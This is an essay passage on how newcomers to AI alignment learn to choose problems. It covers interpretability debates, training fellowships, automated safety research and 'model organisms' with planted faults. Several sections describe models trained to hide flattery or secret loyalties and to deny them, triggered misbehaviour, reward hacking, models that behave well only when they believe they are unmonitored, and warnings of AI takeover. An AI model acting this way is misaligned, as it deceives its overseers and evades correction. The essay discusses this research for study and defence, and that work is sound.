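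In December 2024 Wentworth was gloomier. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm, but he now thought it had settled on problems that were easy to make progress on instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared this to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that alignment is not missing one clever idea, and calls for many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and whether models do what people intend. On this view, the problems that are easy to make progress on make up most of the work, although the post agrees that progress is too slow for the rising stakes.

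The phage group also chose a system that was easy to study, and it succeeded because what its members learned about phage applied to genes in general. Wentworth's complaint is therefore only as strong as his reasons for thinking that we will learn little about more powerful models from today's, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Someone who started in interpretability in 2023 would have learned that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. A *neuron* in a neural network is a unit that combines many numbers into one, its *activation*, which then affects later parts of the network. In the most famous example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called neurons that respond to unrelated things *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents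 more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple version of the idea. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat," 1 and 3 "chair," and 2 and 3 "bread." With three neurons this gains nothing, but n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 512 neurons could represent 130,816 concepts. However, a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, which also looks like bread, so the method works only when few concepts are present at once. If networks do this, a single neuron means little, and researchers must separate these overlapping concepts before they can study the network. They usually did so with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribes the activity of the first as a few active features from a very long list.

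Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped establish this view, then rejected it in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines the circuit, found by Cammarata and Chris Olah in 2019, that introduced superposition to the field. The network appeared to spread a car feature across several unrelated dog neurons and store it there for later use. But Cammarata reports that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons. It was the only such circuit the two ever showed, and to Cammarata's knowledge nobody has published a second. Superposition had other support, including small artificial networks built to display it, but one misread example seems to have persuaded many people.

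Cammarata also retrained the image model with newer design features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model, even by the project's most generous measure.

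Better tools and newer models explain some of this change, but so does the choice of what to count as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Cammarata counts this as one job with an offshoot, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such thresholds and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

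A month later, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire, but it adds "John" to the output both times. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata but doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because a neuron could pass their test and still fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions.

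Doubts about the old view had begun earlier. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In November, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another open model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

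Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, but more neurons overall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token. The group had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim but planned to do so next.

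In Kuhn's terms, researchers had lost confidence in an exemplar and gone back to arguing about the rules. A student who spent 2023 to 2025 mastering sparse autoencoders did what a sensible supervisor would have advised, but now can't be sure how useful the skill is. It may still be very useful. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools, with neurons suiting some parts of a network and other methods the rest.

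Practical uses could help settle the matter, since every camp wants to catch harmful behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose relevant neurons. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results are respectable for a method that needs no training, but they don't give anyone a strong reason to switch.

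### Six points of comparison

Interpretability researchers can at least run experiments that bear on their disagreement. People who want to know how to control *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, mostly can't, so the two subfields need separate columns:

| | Phage group | Macy conferences | Early AI | Interpretability | Controlling superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
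| Agreed question? | Yes | No | Broadly, but with no agreed standard of progress | Broadly, but not about the units to study | About the aim, not the route |
| Cheap, repeatable experiment? | Yes | No | Seldom | Yes, on open models | Only on weaker stand-ins |
| Speed of feedback | Overnight | Hardly any on the main disputes | Fast for a program, slow for the idea behind it | Often days or weeks | Perhaps only after a disaster |
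| Discovery or product? | Discovery | Discovery | Both | Both | A safe product |
| Commercial pressure | Little | Little | Little at first | Considerable | Intense |
| Time available | No deadline | No deadline | Impatient funders from the 1970s | Perhaps a few years | Perhaps a few years |

A third kind of alignment research, which studies how current models behave, looks most like normal science. A researcher who wants a model to lie less or stop cheating on its tasks can borrow methods from machine learning, try a change and measure its effect. The researcher may measure something unimportant, but that can happen under any paradigm.

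Alignment researchers do agree about their aims, and one LessWrong commenter thinks this makes Kuhn a poor guide to the field. The commenter argues that rival schools of physicists could disagree about what counted as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers all want a superintelligence that is good for humanity and are confused about how to get it. The commenter would rather learn from complex engineering such as the Apollo programme, but thinks Kuhn applies better to interpretability, which already has systems to study. But Apollo's engineers could test an engine on the ground and agree on whether it had worked. Another commenter proposed measuring how far alignment is from that position by taking the results that researchers now consider progress and checking what they thought of them when they first appeared. If opinions changed a lot, a newcomer should put less weight on current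 opinions.

Open models serve interpretability somewhat as the treaty phages served molecular biology, since anyone can download the same model and repeat a measurement, as inneratom-ai did within weeks. But the most capable models are closed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on those models, but thinks some probably do. The problem is worse for research on superintelligence, because researchers have to study models weaker than the systems they want to understand. A supervision method may work only as long as the model can't outwit its supervisor, and success on today's models wouldn't reveal that limit.

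Aiming for a safe product also raises the standard of proof. Delbrück's group could ignore lysogeny for years and still make great discoveries about the phages they did study. A biologist would be delighted to understand 97% of a system, but a safety researcher can't ignore the other 3% as easily. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.6 million counting positive and negative activations separately. If researchers didn't understand 3% of those 2.6 million, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, something dangerous could go unnoticed in about 80,000 places.

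Commercial pressure affects what newcomers can see. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. But the phage group was much more open, and students learn much less from conclusions when they can't see the evidence.

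### How much time is there?

Eight years passed between the first phage course in 1945 and the discovery of the double helix in 1953, and nobody would have been harmed if the discovery had taken twenty. Alignment researchers, however, have to finish before AI systems become too powerful to correct, and they don't know when that will be.

The best-known measure of the pace is METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, ten more doublings would take three years and multiply the horizon by 1,024, to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.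 Eight years would allow almost 27 doublings, which would multiply it by about 100 million. That figure is better treated as evidence that the trend must eventually break than as a forecast.

In the same month Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

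Others doubt that the trend is a good guide to real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of any milestone by only a little over four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. At an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of delay. The delay could be much longer if Naam is also right that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing far more slowly than forecast.

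Christiano does not expect people to finish the work themselves. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance that any one of today's methods would keep superintelligence under control at no more than 50%, and said the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during a period of very rapid progress. According to Windows on Theory, AI will help with the experiments but won't be a complete solution. One reason for doubt is that research judgment is among the things models are worst at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The article adds that models are harder to train on tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Human students have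 the same difficulty and may have less time to overcome it. A student who began a five-year apprenticeship today, as long as Richard Lewis's with Newell, would finish two years after the period Christiano was warning about.

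## How do newcomers to alignment research learn to choose problems now?

The main training programmes for alignment research last one to four months, far less than the five years Lewis spent with Newell. MATS runs a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers (*Autumn 2026*). Anthropic runs a fellowship on its own research priorities. ARENA teaches technical skills, and PrincInt runs the PIBBSS fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. AFFINE held its first seminar in 2026 for people who want to rethink the alignment problem.

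| Programme | Length | Who takes part? | Who chooses the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for some | About 120 people per intake | Depends on the mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | More than 200 people since early 2025 | Fellows, from mentors' proposals |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 29 people in early 2026 | A set curriculum, then a one-week project |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | Mostly PhDs and postdocs from other fields | The project must connect the fellow's field with alignment |
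| AFFINE | 1 month | 30 people in 2026 | It required no project |

### Choosing from a menu

Some MATS mentors give fellows much more choice of project than others do. The mentors who work on cybersecurity benchmarks assign a direction and let fellows decide on tactics. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, discusses possible projects with each fellow until they find one that suits both. One biosecurity mentor will consider almost any idea in the area. Anthropic's mentors at MATS pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try projects before they state their preferences.

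Fellows in Anthropic's own programme also choose from pitches, but other researchers screen these first. Baig, Joren and Benton report in *TASTE* that 74 proposals, nearly all written by staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, competed in the first round for the January 2026 intake. Each proposal had to suit one or two people working for four months, which would have ruled out a question that needed three years of thought.

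Having fellows choose among problems that experts already like is sensible for beginners, since a fellow who picked a hopeless problem would waste the whole fellowship. But fellows don't see the rejected proposals or the reasons for rejecting them, which would probably teach them more about taste than the successful ones do. A fellow can produce excellent work this way without learning to find problems. In one project, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Coming up with that experiment took very good taste, but the idea may have been the mentor's.

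ARENA's students spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models, after an optional week on the basics. They get quick feedback on technique, as students did at Cold Spring Harbor, and have one week at the end for a project. ARENA judged its early 2026 course by whether the course recruited good people, improved their skills, introduced them to the field and sped up their careers. It doesn't claim to teach problem choice, so it would be unfair to blame it for not doing so.

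PIBBSS recruits neuroscientists, economists, evolutionary biologists and others who study complex behaviour, and gives each a mentor in AI safety. Exemplars from their own fields may suggest problems that alignment researchers have missed. They may also pick a problem because their old methods fit it, and the mentor has to notice when that happens. In its *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship, PIBBSS reported that it had begun to focus on more concrete directions.

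### Jobs and papers

The programs mostly publish career outcomes. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. In an earlier call for applications, Anthropic said that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower only because recent fellows are still writing. PIBBSS lists places where past fellows have gone, including Oxford, Harvard and Anthropic, but the list doesn't show how many fellows did well. ARENA's students rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10.

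Selection makes the career figures hard to interpret, as it did for the phage course. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis of admissions for summer 2026, counts about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. Someone who can get one of those offers might well have found a job in the field without MATS.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 replied. When asked what the programme had done for them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common answer, but credentials and contacts together received 75 mentions. Alumni who had done well were more likely to reply.

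MATS has tried to measure research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on 393 people who took this test for summer 2026. When an applicant whom at least one mentor wanted was compared with one whom no mentor wanted, the wanted applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time. A general score for skills and experience predicted mentors' interest about as well. The two scores were almost unrelated, so the test seems to measure something different.

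It is less clear whether the test measures taste. Mentors who used it could presumably see the scores, which would make the scores look more predictive than they were. An AI model could also apparently pass the test, since the 24 applicants MATS caught misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants in the top grade.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications from three earlier intakes with the ratings mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, though some of that is probably chance, because each group had only 55 to 67 fellows. The ratings covered knowledge, execution and commitment to the mission, but none was specifically about the choice of problem, so even predicting them well wouldn't tell us who will choose good problems.

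### Two attempts to produce new directions

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran an incubator called Refine that did aim at problem choice. It paid five people for three months to develop alignment agendas radically different from the existing ones. Adam Shimi, who had warned the field against settling on a paradigm too early, ran it. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he judged that none of the five had met that target. They had learned a lot about the alignment problem, and he was happy with much of what they did, but he planned no second group.

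Shimi thought he had advertised in the wrong places. He had used websites and chat groups where people interested in alignment already gathered, so he would not find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he had spent too much time discussing his own ideas and commenting on the participants'. He would have preferred to begin with a brief overview of the field and have everyone find as many flaws as possible in existing accounts of the problem.

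Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training other people to find new directions. An organiser who does this can avoid working out what needs doing and leave that to the next generation. He thought this might be right if there were plenty of time, but he had his own ideas and decided to work on those instead.

Refine is weak evidence that this kind of training can't work. If a good programme gave each participant a one-in-ten chance of producing a new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Three months is also very short. Brenner took longer than that to choose a worm to study, even though he already had a brilliant record and an office full of people to argue with.

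AFFINE's organisers want new directions too, but they didn't ask anyone to produce one. They argue that a programme which needs results within months pushes newcomers to accept somebody else's framing of the problem and do normal science inside it. They told their thirty participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped when the organisers said plainly that they wanted ambitious theory, not problems that anyone could make much progress on in a month.

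Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from one another. An app let participants list topics they were willing to explain, and much of the seminar took place around whiteboards. The organisers chose peer learning partly because good mentors are scarce and partly because they thought having a mentor discourages independence. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. The organisers admit they can't measure the free thinking they were aiming for.

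People who explain an idea at a whiteboard quickly find out whether it is clear, but even excellent conversations, like those of the Macy group, may not show them whether it is true. AFFINE's organisers could learn more by asking participants, before and after the seminar, to list the problems they would work on, and having outsiders compare the lists without knowing which came first.

### Exercises for one person

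A newcomer can also practise outside any programme. Besides having a mentor score a list of ideas, *Research Taste Exercises* suggests four things to do:

- Notice when someone else tries an idea you have had, and compare the result with what you expected.
- Interview researchers about how they choose problems.
- Read the history of science, and ask why some people saw important directions that others ignored.
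- Look for mistakes in your own community's taste, and make the best case you can for a rival school.

Watching other people's projects is the most efficient of these, because the student sees real results without having to do the work. Olah points out that an active researcher may have a hundred ideas for every one they try. But people mostly publish successes, so the researcher will seldom hear about the ideas that failed. The exercise about rival schools is the only one aimed at a bias that all of a student's mentors share.

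Olah also describes three mistakes people make when choosing problems. Some keep working on whatever they happened to start with. He suggests that every year or two they take a week or two to list the alternatives, then ask what they would choose if they were starting from scratch. Others do no research while they wait for a perfect problem, and they would do better to help with someone else's project. Others change their interests into something a supervisor will accept, which tends to produce a compromise nobody would have chosen. They can move to a different group, or adopt the group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them.

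Rachel Prudden contributed a quick check to the same article. You imagine that another group has just published the paper you have in mind, and if you wouldn't be excited to read it, you probably shouldn't write it.

Interpretability mentors often recommend that students predict a mentor's answer before asking for it. If the prediction is wrong, the students restate the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees that they have understood it. They can do the same with experiments by writing down what they expect and later asking whether a failure came from bad luck, clumsy work or a bad idea.

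Predicting the mentor's judgments gives the student far more practice than predicting experiments, but it trains him to agree with the mentor. If the mentor is right about 60% of ideas, a student who predicts him perfectly will also be right about 60%. If the student predicts him correctly 80% of the time, and his errors are independent of the mentor's, he will be right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Only predicting experiments can teach him to judge ideas better than his mentor does. That is a good reason to keep both kinds of record, especially since, in Szegedy's experience, his mentors' criticism caused most of his errors.

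The student's taste will also depend on which mentor he gets. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 proposals written by a language model. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. Overall, this didn't raise their agreement with people outside the discussion. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, outsiders agreed 68% of the time. Agreement was 83% when the confident researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, though fewer than 20 pairs met that condition.

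Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found the text or the task unclear, or didn't know about earlier work. A mentor and student can clear up these disagreements in a few minutes. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations of how AI systems would behave, or weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A student can't learn much from a score alone in those cases, because he needs to know which expectation or weighting produced it. He should also ask how confident the mentor is.

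### Should newcomers value understanding or usefulness?

Interpretability researchers disagree about what those weights should be. Some want a more *pragmatic* field, in which people choose a measurable safety task, such as detecting when a model is lying, and keep the methods that improve the score. Critics think this would gradually stop the field from learning how networks work.

Suppose a student spends three months tracing how a model represents deception and builds a detector that catches 85% of its lies. A classmate spends an afternoon training an ordinary classifier on labelled examples that catches 90%. A pragmatic supervisor would tell the student to drop the project or look for a task where seeing inside the model is an advantage. A supervisor who cares more about understanding would ask what the student had learned about the model, and might tell him to carry on.

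The critics mainly worry that interpretability, being slow and difficult, will often lose such contests even when it is teaching people something. If the score decides which projects continue, researchers will keep the methods that win and stop caring whether they explain anything. One recent method uses a language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary English. Auditors may find it useful, but its developers warn that it can describe reasoning that isn't there.

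History partly supports the critics. The fluctuation test would not have improved any medical score in 1943, and Agre's colleagues discouraged doubts about a problem by expecting anyone who raised them to have a better program. But students need a way to discover that a fashionable method isn't working, and comparing it with something simple is often the easiest. A newcomer should probably make that comparison in the first week. If his method does worse, he has learned that it isn't useful for that task yet, but he still has to decide whether the understanding is worth having.

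The choice of problem depends largely on how much time is left before dangerous AI arrives. Someone who expects it within three years has little reason to pursue knowledge that will take ten to become useful. So a supervisor who teaches a student to prefer one kind of project is also passing on a forecast, and should tell the student what it is.

### When AI agents do the engineering

AI agents can now do much of the work that used to fill a newcomer's first years, including some of the choosing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and started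 again. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, this cost about $130 in model fees, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's time.

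Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contests favored the agents. The researchers couldn't see their scores and try again, and they had about four ideas for each fault, while the agents had about 150 attempts. Even if both sides' ideas had been equally good, the agents would have had the best one about 97% of the time and won all seven contests about 80% of the time. In a more informative comparison, thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that began from the agents' own. Newcomers may therefore now add little by suggesting methods for a fault that already has good tests.

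People still chose the faults and the tests. When agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to new situations, so people had to pick several tests that measured the same fault in different ways. That requires a clear idea of what the fault is.

Models are less reliable at guessing which experiments a new finding needs. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, a 2026 post, gave seven models only the main result of each of four alignment papers and asked them to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper. Between them, the models proposed all eight of the hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Results varied more between papers than between models.

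In the difficult paper, researchers trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. It behaved well unless a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the hidden experiments connected this to a training technique that explicitly asks for bad behaviour in the prompt, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. None of the tested models made that connection, but several proposed sensible experiments that the paper didn't contain, such as making the fish recipes safe and the other recipes poisonous. The test counts these as misses, so it partly measures whether the models' ideas resemble those of a particular group of authors. Four papers are also too few to say much about the models' taste in general.

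Judging whole proposals is closer to choosing a problem. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strongly preferred one of the two. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and the rest did no better than chance. Fable 5's score might be luck, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about that well roughly half the time. But its score rose from 48% when it had more time to think, which suggests some real ability. The models tended to overrate proposals that answered the question in the prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Models released since August 2026 may well do better.

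Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals, which they judged the best of 40, in the competition for the Anthropic fellowship. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and no one noticed that AI had written them. An average proposal therefore already takes little effort to produce, and newcomers should probably spend their time learning to recognise the few that are much better than average.

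Agents could help by giving students many more results. If they let a researcher finish a project every two weeks, he could show in about six years, instead of 50, that he isn't guessing. But he would only practice on questions that agents can answer in two weeks, and he would have to notice when they had answered badly. Students used to learn to spot bad experiments by running many experiments themselves. Olah suggested that students who lack hands-on knowledge help with someone else's project, but if agents do all the work on that project too, students may have to run some experiments themselves just to learn how they go wrong.

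## Which of the historical practices might transfer to alignment research?

The phage group agreed on seven viruses and one host, which gave its students a standard set of organisms to experiment on. Of the historical practices, this one has the closest counterpart in alignment research. Five others might also transfer: a short course in which newcomers repeat key experiments, small regular meetings with blunt criticism, recruitment from other disciplines, long-term funding with freedom to choose what to work on, and written self-criticism by insiders.

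The phage group had most of these practices at once, so we can't tell from its history what any of them would do alone. The Macy conferences come closest to isolating some of them. They had meetings and participants from many disciplines but no shared system, and the field of cybernetics fragmented. Summers ends his history by presenting the phage group as a model for forming a discipline. Arun finds it odd that Summers credits the group in his title with founding molecular biology, because Summers argues in the book that no single group did.

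### Phages, open models and planted faults

A shared test system improves judgment mainly by giving people more results they can interpret. Suppose ten groups each build a tool for finding faults in AI models, and each tests its tool on a different model. A high score might mean a good tool or an easy model. If all ten groups use the same model, a student can compare any two of the tools, which makes 45 comparisons. The student can practise by predicting each result before looking.

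A field that agrees on an organism still has to build the resources for studying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reproduces Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli's list of what the most successful laboratory organisms had. They were easy to keep and breed, and the biologists studying them had community databases, free exchange of materials and data, long-term government funding, and centres that supplied standard stocks. Biologists have also used flatworms and axolotls widely, but have never built all of these resources for them.

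Open language models meet some of these conditions better than phages did. Every copy of a model is identical, whereas phage stocks drift. Subedi and Barr (2021), in *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, compared T4 from an ampoule sealed in 1972 with two current laboratory stocks. They found eight genetic differences in one and 13 in the other, though all three grew the same way.

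Open models also let outsiders follow up results from companies. Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an outside team's effort to find out why. The team had neither the weights of Anthropic's model nor the details of its training, so it couldn't tell whether the result held for other models and had to rebuild the experiment with open models before studying it.

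If a tool reports that an ordinary open model is hiding something, though, nobody can check, because there is no answer key. Alignment researchers therefore also train known faults into models and call the results *model organisms*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 faults, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, into a model in two different ways, and then trained the model not to confess, also in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). An AI investigator identified the fault 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best extra tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue.

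Biologists use the term "model organism" more narrowly, for a naturally occurring species that many people have studied in depth. *On model organisms*, a 2026 post, lists several AI systems that people study in this way but finds only one clear match, Google's open Gemma series. It compares the AuditBench models to mice bred to develop a disease. A mouse with liver cancer may be a poor guide to a patient with the same disease, partly because the mouse is usually young and otherwise healthy.

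How realistic a planted fault must be depends on its purpose. Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed model organisms. A worst-case organism makes the problem as hard as possible, in the hope that a safety method that works on it will also work on real models. It can be quite unrealistic as long as the problem really is harder than in real models. Natural organisms show that a plausible training process can produce a fault. Constructed organisms imitate an AI that people fear so that researchers can learn how it would behave, but researchers learn little if the imitation is bad. One reader added that a model organism can show that a failure is possible, but never that it is impossible.

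| | Agreed phages | Open language models | Models with planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the right answer in advance? | No | No | Yes, for the planted fault |
| Do copies differ between laboratories? | Slightly, after decades | No | No, but training recipes do |
| How long do they stay useful? | About 80 years so far | Perhaps a year or two | About as long as the model underneath |
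| What might they leave out? | Dormant viruses | Faults that only stronger models have | Faults that nobody thought of planting |

### Organisms that are too easy or too damaged

Knowing the answer doesn't help much if the training leaves other clues to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a simple test of 33 organisms. Researchers ran random web text through each model before and after the extra training, and averaged the change in its internal activity over the first five tokens. They then added this change back in while the model answered unrelated questions. With the change added, a model trained to express a love of cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering a cosy cat coffee. An AI investigator with access to such clues was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than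 investigators that could only chat with the model.

Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of these traces. Companies train their models on very varied material, so a student who practised only on narrowly trained model organisms would probably greatly overestimate how well the tools work.

Damage to an organism can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released organisms that each followed a hidden rule, for example about when to buy a car. The organisms' conversation scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning looked much less natural. When asked to explain a decision, one gave no reason, because its training had rewarded only "yes" or "no." Wang and colleagues then retrained the organisms with a gentler method. A simple tool for reading internal activity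 improved more on the organisms that regained more of their general ability. None of the 11 earlier studies they surveyed had fully reported whether its organisms could still hold a normal conversation.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training recipe by using seven methods to plant three harmless quirks in models, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some versions were still far easier to read than others, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Versions with the quirk woven into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, were often among the hardest to read. A student who compares two tools on one model organism may therefore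 learn only which tool suits that recipe.

Researchers can repair some of this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five faulty models with a control that saw the same user prompts but learned only good answers, so any damage from the training itself should show up in both. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the faulty model part of the way back towards the original. If W₀ is the original model's weights and W₁ the faulty model's, the new weights are

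W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where q is between 0 and 1. A lower q restores more of the model's ordinary behaviour but weakens the fault.

Josh Clymer, who supervised trainees building such a collection, argues in *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* that variety matters more than realism. He says that to find out whether a vaccine would work on him, he would look at trials on thousands of different people rather than search for his double. He would like hundreds or thousands of organisms, which helps if their weaknesses differ, but a thousand made from one recipe could all share the same weakness. Even among the seven phages, T2, T4 and T6 turned out to be close relatives, so a result that held in all three was weaker evidence about viruses in general than it seemed.

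### What a convenient system leaves out

A student who kept strictly to the treaty's agreed material would have lacked the right hosts, as well as the right viruses, for studying dormant phages. *Lysogenic Induction* recounts how Lwoff's group first activated a dormant phage with ultraviolet light in 1950, in the soil bacterium *Bacillus megaterium*. Soon afterwards, researchers found another dormant phage in *E. coli* K12, a different strain from the treaty's *E. coli* B.

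Open models may have a similar gap. Many alignment researchers worry most about a model that notices it is being tested and behaves well until it is free to do otherwise. Clymer's trainees tried to build models like this, mainly from Llama 3.3 70B. It was poor at reasoning about its situation, so in most of the tasks they told it whether it was being monitored. This was another case of studying what was within reach rather than what mattered most, but Clymer could say how far apart he thought the two were. He called these model organisms "too toy" for the results to transfer even to current frontier models.

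A narrower problem with a list of planted faults is that somebody had to think of each one. A student who trains on AuditBench could become very good at finding its 14 kinds of misbehaviour without learning how to look for others. The student might also learn to look for side effects of the models' training. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that some of the smaller AuditBench models keep mentioning PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from their training documents. They mentioned it in 15.2% of 18,584 responses, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. In the comments, a member of another team described a tool that searches for such leaks and finds the planted fault 73% of the time, more often than any other tool tested so far. He considered this a problem because a model that was actually deceiving people would not leak its training data this way.

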